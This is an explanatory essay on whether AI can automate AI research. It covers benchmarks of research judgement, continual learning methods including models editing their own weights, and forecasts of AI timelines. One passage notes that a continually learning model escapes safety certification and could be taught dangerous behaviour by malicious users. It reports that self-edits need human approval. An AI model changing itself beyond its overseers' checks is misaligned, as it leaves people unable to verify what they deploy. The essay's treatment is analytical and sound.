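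Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that judgement improves at the same rate in an AI company's large experiments as in small, quick ones on a single chip.

To make the test more like real research, they also hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, so the models had to work out for themselves what progress would look like. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance. Human experts would probably have done worse without a score too, but none tried this version. The two multipliers fell by similar proportions, so there is no evidence here that progress from older to newer models is slower when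 the score is hidden.

In the transcripts, the best human researchers first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result would hold. The lower cost of AI runs may partly make up for this weakness, since an average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. A company could buy 32 runs for the price of one expert and keep the best result, but only where a reliable score can identify it.

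### Predicting which ideas will work

A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, given a description of each and the results of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend since GPT-4 Turbo continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. This is much slower than the three-month doubling might suggest, so models may be getting more efficient mainly by choosing and combining experiments well, without being able to predict each result accurately.

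Judging a whole research proposal seems to be harder. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test, also called TASTE, in which models predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements, and the test includes only the pairs on which they were most confident. Fable 5 agreed with them on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other experienced researchers. The weakest models did no better than chance. With so few pairs, Fable's true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Another limitation is that the test measures agreement with researchers, who can all be wrong about an unusual idea.

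Companies could train models on such preferences, as they already do to make chatbots' answers more helpful. One of the test's creators doubts that this would be enough, writing in a discussion of *TASTE* that it is unclear how well training on one such research test would carry over to others, and that models would probably be much stronger already if it were easy.

Models' choices between two research options can also be unstable. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests 14 models on 502 questions about long research and engineering tasks, each with two possible answers. Many models changed their answer when the options appeared in the opposite order, so the test counts an answer as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders. A model guessing at random would pass about a quarter of the questions.

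*TastyBench* measures a paper's success by citations instead of expert opinion. Models were poor at predicting which papers from early 2024 would gain citations fastest. The test's creators consider citation speed a decent measure of how much a paper helped the field, but researchers also cite papers because the topic is fashionable or the authors are famous.

*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, reports a test with a more favourable result for AI. Claude proposed the next step in a research project, and another copy of Claude compared the proposal with what the human had done. This second copy could see how the project had ended. It preferred Opus 4.7's proposal 50% of the time and Mythos's 60%. The blogger takes 50% to mean that human judgement is no longer better than the model's. But the test seems to start from points just before the human took a detour.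 If so, it mostly covers decisions that turned out badly for the human, and a model could do better on half of them while being a worse researcher than the human overall.

Using more agents doesn't necessarily improve judgement, either. *rTaste* compares how well single agents and teams of agents running on the same model propose small, cheap experiments for testing an idea. On average, the teams' proposals were not measurably better than the single agents'. OpenAI could run an estimated 20 million AI researchers, but if they all misjudge ideas in the same way, adding more of them will produce more experiments without much better choices.

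### Discoveries that begin elsewhere

Roberta Raileanu, who leads a Google DeepMind team working on open-ended AI, thinks better search will not be enough. In a 2026 talk, described in Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), she argued that most breakthroughs depend on finding the right problem, and that the steps towards them often look useless for the final goal. Someone trying to build a computer in the 1800s would not have succeeded by improving the abacus. Computers needed the vacuum tube, which engineers developed to amplify radio signals, and a search that kept only improvements to the abacus would have discarded the tube.

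Raileanu therefore wants AI systems to keep a varied collection of ideas and to value novelty as well as performance. Novelty is hard to measure usefully, since a random idea can be new but worthless. For now, she suggests letting a language model judge which ideas people would find interesting. This may preserve some odd but promising ideas, but it depends on the same kind of judgement that the models lack in TASTE.

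However, AI companies may not need many discoveries of this kind. Clark compares most AI research to building with Lego, and Patel thinks a persistent search through known ideas could have found the transformer. TasteVal gives this view some support. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the solutions that AI systems had submitted. None of these solutions, and none of the human experts' solutions, contained a component missing from the published literature. Of the experts' solutions, 72% combined existing methods, 20% adjusted a known recipe, and 8% changed an existing method in some important way. Most solutions from the AI systems' more successful runs also combined existing methods.

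The human results show that experts can make progress on such tasks without inventing anything. They don't show how far a whole field can progress that way, because 40 hours of experiments on one chip leave little room for invention. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

The transformer supports both sides of the argument. Trying to raise translation scores produced a breakthrough, but it turned out to matter most outside translation, as Raileanu would expect. An AI company might benefit from such discoveries by having agents try to improve many different scores at once and test each successful method on other problems. The company would still need a way to notice when a method with modest results in one field could be important in another.

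### Which results would change people's minds

Narayanan and Kapoor would have to reconsider if newer agents passed a larger set of shadow evaluations. The strongest version of this test would use twenty or more unpublished questions and give human researchers the same six days. Reviewers would grade the papers without knowing who wrote them. If the agents' papers did as well as the human ones, lack of judgement would no longer be a good reason to think full automation is far away.

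Narayanan and Kapoor could be proved wrong about AI progress without such a result. Suppose agents spent a year choosing and running a company's experiments, aiming only for measurable improvements, and the company's models also became much better at tasks that are hard to score. Narrow improvements would then have led to the broad progress they doubt.

Patel and Clark should become less confident if agents keep getting faster at reaching the experts' scores but their final results stop improving. The same is true if new models still fail shadow evaluations in the same ways after companies train them on the companies' own records of failed research. That would suggest agents can search known methods very efficiently but still need people to tell them when to look somewhere else.

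## Whether learning from experience needs a new method

People acquire much of their research judgement by making mistakes. A researcher who once mistook a quirk of a test for a real improvement will probably watch for that error in later projects. An AI agent can also learn from a mistake during a project, but it usually starts the next one without the lesson. Many cautious optimists think that making such lessons last, a problem known as continual learning, will require a new method. Others think companies can get most of the benefit from longer context, better notes and frequent retraining.

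### Three places to keep a lesson

Suppose an agent working on the arithmetic project finds that the test has too many hard problems, which favours the sorted model. The general lesson is to check what a test contains before believing a gain measured on it.

At that moment the lesson is in the agent's context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. This includes its instructions, the output of its programs and its own earlier reasoning. The agent can use the lesson in its next step. But when the window is full, the software around the model either deletes the oldest text or has the model replace it with a summary, which is called compaction.

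In a long project, small losses add up. An agent that produces 500,000 tokens a day, the rate Chan and colleagues assume, would in 60 days fill a window of 175,000 tokens

60 × 500,000 / 175,000 = 171 times

If each summary had a 1% chance of leaving out the lesson, the chance that the lesson would remain after all 171 summaries would be 0.99^171, or 18%. With a window ten times as large, the chance would be 84%.

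The agent can avoid this by writing the lesson in a file that it can reread after the project ends. But it has to recognize that the lesson is worth writing down, word it so that it makes sense later, and open the file at the right moment. Another agent planning a project on images could make the same mistake, but may never find a note headed "arithmetic test has too many hard problems". The note can also go out of date. If the team replaces the test, an agent that trusts the note may correct for a flaw that no longer exists.

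A model's weights, the numbers set by training, store the information it can use without looking anything up. Using the model doesn't normally change them, so to put the lesson there, the company has to save the project's record, turn it into training examples and train on them. A later model might then treat a test on images cautiously, without searching for a note. The lesson is lost if nobody selects the record, if the examples are too small a part of the training data to make a difference, or if later training overwrites it.

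*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their lives before the illness but can't form new long-term memories. Such a person can still keep a diary, and much of the disagreement is about how far a language model can make up for the same limitation by keeping good notes.

### What GPT-6 Astra's game scores show

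The best-known recent evidence on learning during a task comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a player gets an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. It also deleted the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI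 estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With the Provider Adapter, it kept its reasoning and compacted long conversations. The amount of reasoning before each move also varied.

| Reasoning effort | Only its own notes kept | Its own context kept |
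|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns use the same weights, so the difference comes from what the model could retain. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with its context and no reasoning effort than with notes and maximum effort. This is evidence against notes alone being enough, since one of the most capable models available did much worse when it had to rely on them. The gap may be smaller for other models, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in context.

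Astra also learned quickly. When it kept its context and ran at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage here. AI therefore no longer always needs more experience than a person to learn something new.

However, the test doesn't measure lasting learning. Astra's weights didn't change during the test, and the score doesn't depend on whether earlier games helped with later ones. The games also have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most research projects. A video editor who learns a client's taste over six months has to remember for much longer, and the client may never state the rules.

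### Why training during use is hard

A company could try to make such learning last by training the model a little after every task. In the simplest version, the weights change by a small step that reduces the error on the new example:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where the gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Nothing in this formula protects what the model already knows. The same weights support many skills, so a step that improves the new answer can spoil old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

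In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested how well a small model remembered earlier facts as it learned new ones. They trained it on 20 invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they trained the model on each fact in just two fixed formats, by the end it answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. The original model, given the relevant fact in its prompt, scored 91%, though under more lenient grading.

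The researchers then varied how they trained the model on one fact and on the ten that followed. The later training determined how well the model retained the original fact. The model still answered 44–48% of questions about that fact when the later training used varied examples, but only 8–9% when it used repeated statements. So even if the agent in the arithmetic project learned its lesson from varied examples, it might lose that lesson if it were trained on repeated statements about something else a week later.

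The model partly retained even the facts on which it now failed every question. It still assigned the original statements a higher probability than it had before learning them, typically keeping 69% of the increase. Part of the problem may therefore be in retrieving knowledge. Most of the facts also contradicted what the model already knew, so larger models learning ordinary facts might do better.

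Researchers must also sometimes abandon what they have learned. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating the same model, and no method was best at both keeping and replacing knowledge. One method kept the model close to its own earlier answers, and after the model was updated on three subjects in sequence, none of its scores was below its starting point. But methods of this kind had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning was better at that, though noisy rewards could mislead it. Rewriting only the model's instructions raised its finance score by almost 40%, but the model lost nearly all of that gain when it moved on to biology.

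Outside such experiments, feedback is scarce. A client may reply a week later that a report "isn't quite right" without explaining why, and may be wrong. A bad habit is much harder to find and remove from billions of weights than a bad note is to delete. Cost is another obstacle. One set of weights can serve millions of users, but a model that learns separately for each customer needs a different set for each. Companies can reduce this cost by training only a small add-on for each customer.

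Safety checks also stop being reliable when a model keeps changing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning is this loss of certification, rather than the computing time. Test reports, customers' checks and red-team reviews, in which people try to make the model misbehave, all apply to one fixed set of weights. If the model learns every day, Monday's test results may not hold on Friday, and a malicious user might deliberately teach it something dangerous. *In-Cell Learning* proposes a form of learning that leaves the released file unchanged, but somebody still has to check any new behaviour.

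### How much practice a model needs

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example or attempt. A rough comparison of reading shows how far apart people and models are. Suppose a person hears and reads 30,000 words a day. By the age of 20, that comes to

30,000 × 365 × 20 = 219 million words

A model that trains on 20 trillion tokens, or about 15 trillion words, gets nearly 70,000 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the person also learns by seeing and acting, and the model learns many more languages and facts. But models still have plenty of room to learn more from each example.

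The difference matters more for research when the examples are experiments. A common form of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that are better than average. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, used 16 attempts in each round. If the only possible results are success and failure and all 16 attempts fail, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the round. The chance of this is

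0.95^16 = 44% if the model succeeds 5% of the time, and 0.99^16 = 85% if it succeeds 1% of the time

If each attempt is a three-day training run, a round takes 48 days of machine time, whether or not the model learns anything. A person might learn the same lesson from one failed run by looking at the data and working out what went wrong.

A model can also do this while the failed run is in its context, as Astra did in the games. Current models can learn from very few examples in context, but they need far more to learn by updating their weights. Several new methods try to combine the two kinds of learning.

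### Methods that put experience into the weights

One approach is to keep training the model on the text it is reading. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), the model predicts each token in a batch of about 1,000, then adjusts its weights based on its errors before moving to the next batch. It can look back directly at only the latest 8,000 tokens, so it has to keep anything older in its weights. To limit forgetting, this training updates only the last quarter of the network's layers, and part of each of those layers stays fixed. An earlier stage of training prepares the model to learn well this way.

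With 3 billion weights, such a model used longer texts as well as an ordinary transformer did, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues compare the model to a student who remembers the ideas of a first lecture but not the lecturer's first word. This kind of memory would suit general lessons better than exact details, such as an experiment's settings. But they measured how well the model continued a single long text, which is very different from retaining a lesson through a year of projects.

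*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. Given a passage, the model might list its implications. A training program updates the model's weights using this list, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The model learns to write material that leads to better answers. MIT News quotes Zweiger comparing this material to a "study sheet", and adds that the model can also choose how fast and how long to train.

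O'Neill and colleagues found that varied examples worked much better than repetition, which suggests why study sheets could help. But Zweiger and colleagues found that performance on earlier tasks still declined as the updates accumulated. SEAL also needs a lot of computing power, because testing a study sheet requires training on it. People wrote the template for the original study sheets, but in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model writes its own templates.

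Behrouz and colleagues at Google try to reduce forgetting by changing the model's design. In their account, an ordinary transformer has memory at only two speeds. Its attention responds to every new token, while its long-term memory doesn't change after training. Their model, Hope, adds parts that update at speeds in between. The faster parts pick up new information sooner but also lose it sooner. If a fast part loses something, it may be able to recover some of it from a slower part. They report promising results in learning new languages and answering questions about new texts, but they didn't test whether Hope gets better at a job over several months.

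In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues had a model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights without any training. In each session, the model received its weights and its graded answers to practice math problems. It could write programs to inspect and change the weights, and run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited version with the original. The researchers' software then tested the edit on problems the model had not seen, and the model decided whether to submit it.

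The best edit, which added 0.5 to one kind of setting throughout the network, raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems. The original model often repeated a sentence until it reached the token limit, and fewer answers ran out of tokens after the edit. In one session, the original model found that 80.5% of its answers were unfinished but that 96% of the finished ones were correct. So the gain probably came mostly from finishing more answers, and there was little sign that the model had learned new mathematics.

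The model submitted an edit in only three of the eight sessions that Fan and colleagues report under this procedure. Continual learning requires gains to build on one another, but each session started from the original weights. Smaller models in the same family made no edit or broke themselves. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication by 26 November, and notes that Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every new version a model makes of itself.

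A related experiment at MIT suggests the same limit. According to The Rio Times, GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. The edit stopped that model from repeating itself endlessly, but Astra couldn't improve another small model that rarely repeated itself. Direct editing may be a good way to repair a specific fault, but neither experiment shows that it can store what a researcher learns from a year of work.

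### What context, notes and retraining can do instead

If experience is so hard to put into a model's weights, it may be better to keep it outside them. Mirtaheri and colleagues compared the two approaches by giving a model with 9 billion weights sequences of related tasks in four settings. The model could carry over changed weights, records of past successes in its context, both or neither. They scored its first attempts at each task, before it could learn from that task.

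| Carried over from earlier tasks | Code repository | Everyday apps | Simulated laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Changed weights | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Past successes in context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Putting records of past successes in the model's context helped about two and a half times as much as training its weights, and doing both added little. But with the records in context, the model increasingly submitted answers in the database tasks without running a single query to check the data. Training the weights as well restored much of the checking. Each sequence had at most 44 tasks, and the relative benefit of the two methods could change over thousands of tasks, because most of the records would no longer fit in the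 context.

Larger models also gain from context, but much less than they could. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave some of the best models of spring 2026 sequences of tasks in six fields. In one, the model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing names, and halfway through, the names change. They measured how much of the possible improvement came from experience:

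gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained 25.4%. With a notepad instead, the same model gained 18.2%. The same change reduced GPT-5.4's gain from 20.1% to 7.8%, although a different memory system did as well as the full history. A common failure was sticking to an early mistaken belief despite feedback that it was wrong. Astra's results suggest that newer models might do better, but those results come from games whose rules stay the same.

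Part of the problem may be that models write poor notes. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a Mistral model with fixed weights succeeded on 6.4% of tasks without memory, 10.3% with stored experience and 17.0% with stored instructions. With memory built by Anthropic's Sonnet, it succeeded on 28.9%. Sonnet's memory may have been better because Sonnet had solved more of the tasks, but the result shows that a weaker model can use good notes that it couldn't have written itself. If poor notes are part of the problem, notes should become a better substitute for learning as models get stronger.

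Frequent retraining could add what agents learn to the model's weights. OpenAI's two latest flagship models came out about two months apart. If companies retrained on their agents' records that often, agents would not have to rely on notes for long to keep a lesson. The company can mix old examples with the new ones to prevent forgetting. It can also test the finished model before releasing it, which avoids the safety problem of a model that changes every day.

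Retraining doesn't make a model more sample-efficient. A lesson that appears once in a company's records may have no effect unless a person or a model turns it into many varied examples. For most jobs, the company that trains the model also doesn't have the records or isn't allowed to use them. An accounting firm's clients, for example, are unlikely to want their accounts in the training data of a model that their competitors use. The firm would have to rely on notes or on a separate add-on to the model.

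### Whether AI research needs continual learning more than other work

AI companies can train an internal research model on the same programs and experiments that its agents will work with next month. Thousands of agents at one company could use the same lesson, whereas an accounting agent has to learn different conventions at every firm. This is a good argument for Patel's view that AI could automate AI research before it can learn on the job as a person does.

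On the other hand, past data doesn't fully cover new research. When a team tries a new training method, its first ten experiments may be the only evidence about how the method behaves, and the team can't wait two months for a model to be retrained on them. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, a short post by an AI researcher, lists learning continually over many experiments as one of the abilities needed for real automated research. Old lessons can also become harmful, since a rule that worked for last year's models may fail for this year's.

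Ten experiments fit easily into a context window. At 2,000 tokens per report, a 175,000-token window holds 87. Drawing the right conclusion from them is harder. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, experience helped the best system a great deal in predicting sales and mapping radio signals, but hardly at all in the two tasks most like research, working on a codebase and comparing medical studies. In the medical studies, the models seemed to be misled by correlations, as a careless team would be by the four-point gain in the arithmetic project, and more memory wouldn't have corrected this.

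Some of what researchers learn is also difficult to write down, such as a feeling that a training run is about to go wrong. Retraining could teach a model this if the logs contain the early signs and what happened next. But somebody has to decide which of many thousands of logs contain a real pattern and which contain only a coincidence. A company's researchers can do this now, but agents would need some of the judgement that the retraining is supposed to give them.

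## How well technology timelines can be predicted

Forecasters have to turn their views on research judgement, learning from experience and computing power into dates. People have long tried to predict when new technologies will arrive, and some experts have been badly wrong about their own fields, predicting advances much too early or much too late.

### Experts who misjudged their own field

In 1901, after a disappointing summer of glider tests, Wilbur Wright predicted that people would not fly for a very long time, though accounts differ on how long. In a November 1908 speech, reproduced in *Great Aviation Quotes*, he said he had told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. According to Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, he wrote that it would not happen "within our lifetime", and Orville later remembered the remark as a thousand years.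 The brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that hopes of releasing useful energy by splitting atoms were "moonshine", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933). The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech the next day. He thought of the chain reaction, in which each atom that splits sets off others, that afternoon, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*. Szilard recalled in *England 1933* that the idea came to him while he was pondering Rutherford's remark. The first chain reaction took place on 2 December 1942.

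In a fuller version of the remark, Rutherford spoke only of the means and knowledge then available. He was right about those, since nobody could have built a reactor with what physicists knew that day. But they were only one idea and nine years of work away from one, which is much closer than "moonshine" suggests.

Early AI researchers made the opposite mistake. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" (RealClearBooks, *Computers Don't Give a Damn*, 2020). Open Philanthropy (2016) suggests that such optimism arose partly because some researchers expected it to be fairly easy to find out how the human mind works. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. The philosopher Hubert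 Dreyfus, a well-known sceptic, wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, which was true at the time, but a program beat him two years later.

These stories are a poor guide to how accurate experts usually are, because people repeat forecasts that were spectacularly wrong and forget those that were roughly right or hard to judge. Wright also made a forecast that is hard to judge, and few collections of famous predictions include it. He said in his 1908 speech that his mistake had made him refrain from all prediction ever since. Yet in a letter from the same year, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he stood by his forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in 1909, so the forecast was too pessimistic if Blériot's aircraft counts as independent of the Wrights' work,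 which is debatable.

### What larger samples show

To avoid cherry-picking, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected as many AI forecasts as they could for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. A forecast of twenty years made in 1965 and another made in 2005 can't both be right, so many of these forecasters were probably giving a conventional answer. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of about twenty years, but a weaker reason to distrust forecasts of one or two years, which were rare in 2012.

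Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

Most forecasts of human-level AI are hard to score because their dates have not yet come. Forecasts of technology costs are easier to score. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that were clearly getting cheaper. For each technology, they chose past dates, extended the trend from the years before each date, and compared the forecast with the actual cost. This produced more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

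In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and nothing later undoes the shock. Long forecasts are uncertain because the shocks add up, and because the forecaster has to estimate the average from a few years of data. The variance of the forecast error grows in proportion to

t + t²/m

where t is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data. The t²/m part comes from the error in the estimated trend. METR's time-horizon record starts with models from 2019, so it covers about seven years. With m = 7, the formula gives

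1 + 1/7 = 1.14 at one year, and 5 + 25/7 = 8.57 at five years

The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 2.7 times as large at five years as at one.

Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable. For the fastest ones, the typical yearly shock was roughly three-quarters of the average yearly improvement. A forecast for such a technology would typically miss by

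0.76 × √1.14 = 0.8 years' worth of progress at one year, and 0.76 × √8.57 = 2.2 at five years

If AI is similar, its rapid progress doesn't make the date of the next milestone easy to predict, even a year ahead.

AI may also be harder to forecast than these technologies. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to exclude nuclear power, and for decades experts expected it to cost about a third of what it did in the United States. The ability to do AI research also has no natural unit, unlike cost, which can be measured in units such as dollars per watt of solar capacity. A forecaster can therefore get the trend right but have picked the wrong thing to predict.

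### From two working days to a month

The time horizon is the closest thing AI has to a long cost record. METR's last usable value was 16 hours, in May 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, so to reach it the horizon has to double

log₂(167/16) = 3.4 times

How soon AI reaches a month-long time horizon depends on which years the forecaster uses to estimate the trend. METR's measurements since 2024 give a doubling time of 89 days, and those since 2023 give 131 days. A doubling time of 207 days is close to the seven months estimated from the longer record. At these rates, AI would get there about 300, 440 or 700 days after May 2026, in March 2027, July 2027 or April 2028.

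Changing the start or the target can move the date just as much. The table gives the number of days from May 2026.

| Start and target | Doublings | 89 days each | 131 days each | 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours to a month | 3.4 | 300 | 440 | 700 |
| 8.5 hours to a month | 4.3 | 380 | 560 | 890 |
| 55 hours to a month | 1.6 | 140 | 210 | 330 |
| 16 hours to a working year | 7.0 | 620 | 910 | 1,440 |
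| 16 hours to a month, at 80% success | 5.4 | 480 | 710 | 1,110 |

The starting values of 8.5 and 55 hours are the ends of METR's interval. A working year is 2,000 hours. The last row uses the curve from the first section with k = 1. On that curve, a model needs a 50% horizon of four months to succeed at 80% of month-long tasks. To succeed at 99% of them, it would need a 50% horizon of 99 months. Reaching that takes ten doublings, or about 890 days at the fastest rate. The earliest date in the table was in September 2026 and the latest is in 2030. Nobody can check whether AI reached the required horizon by the earliest date, because METR's tasks can't measure one that long.

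The kind of task matters even more. Redwood Research estimated that on work that was easy to check and needed few new ideas, the horizon was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected a ratio of about four. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, the horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's. If the same ratios applied to the 16-hour value, AI could already handle easily checked tasks of 320 hours, almost two working months, but company tasks of only five to eight hours. The horizon on company tasks would still need four to five doublings to reach a month.

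A month-long horizon would not by itself mean that AI research had been automated, because the measure covers only tasks that someone has already defined and can score.

Even for programming alone, forecasters disagree about how long the tasks that AI can complete must be. When the AI Futures Project made its forecasts in April 2025, one member thought that AI would be a superhuman coder once it succeeded at 80% of tasks lasting 1.5 months. Eli Lifland thought the tasks would have to last ten years. That is 80 times as long, which adds 6.3 doublings, or 560 to 1,310 days at the rates in the table. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project considered uncertainty about the required length a serious weakness of the method, and wasn't sure that any finite length would be enough.

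### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. The scenario's timeline was faster than its authors' median forecasts, which they have since revised several times.

| Date | Milestone | Forecast | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
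| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 from the model, 2030 as Lifland's own median | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | About three years later than the old model's date | They expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland) | New methods gave slightly earlier dates |
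| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all six authors), without a deliberate slowdown | METR's study of Anthropic |

A superhuman coder is slightly more capable than an automated coder, and a superhuman AI researcher is more capable than either. So Lifland now expects a harder milestone to arrive about three years earlier than the date he predicted in April 2025 for an easier one.

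The most detailed criticism of the April 2025 model came from titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name. The forecasters had given a weight of about 40% to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so an endless series of doublings takes

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. titotal pointed out that it could start at a nanosecond and still reach any target before the end of 2029. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date stayed in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters had also treated the 10% as certain, though the result depended heavily on it.

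titotal then ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped it up by only 3–30%. titotal also drew two curves that fitted METR's measurements about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Lifland accepted some of these points, disputed others and changed the model. The December 2025 version still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. When another reader assumed that each doubling was no easier than the last, the model's date for an automated coder moved to 2042. The faster progress of 2026 makes the group's early forecast look better, but it doesn't resolve titotal's criticism of the reasoning behind it. METR could no longer measure the time horizon reliably after May, so it can't be used to tell which curve was right.

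In August 2026 the group began to rely mainly on estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. In the simplest version, the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. That gives

log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) × 5 = 21 months, or May 2028

This method has a clearer target than the time horizon, but its starting value is much less certain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for the present speed-up. With that starting value, the same calculation gives 44 months, or spring 2030.

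The group also checked *AI 2027* against events. In August it judged, from several measures including revenue and test scores, that progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues looked only at how much AI accelerates AI progress, which is the most important quantity in the group's forecasts. From METR's study they estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, five months ahead of the scenario. The model had badly underestimated this acceleration. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of the model.

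They then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much speed-up each point on the capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
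| Keep only the full model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the methods rely heavily on evidence from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or its tests overstate its progress, several of the dates are too early. METR considered the staff's productivity estimates very weak evidence. The February date also moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because growth over the summer and autumn is then slower than in most of the other runs.

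The last method also takes METR's estimate as correct. When a model gives an event a chance of less than 4% and somebody then reports it, the event may have happened, but the report may also be wrong. Suppose that METR would report a speed-up this large 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The chance that it is real would then be

0.04 × 0.6 / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

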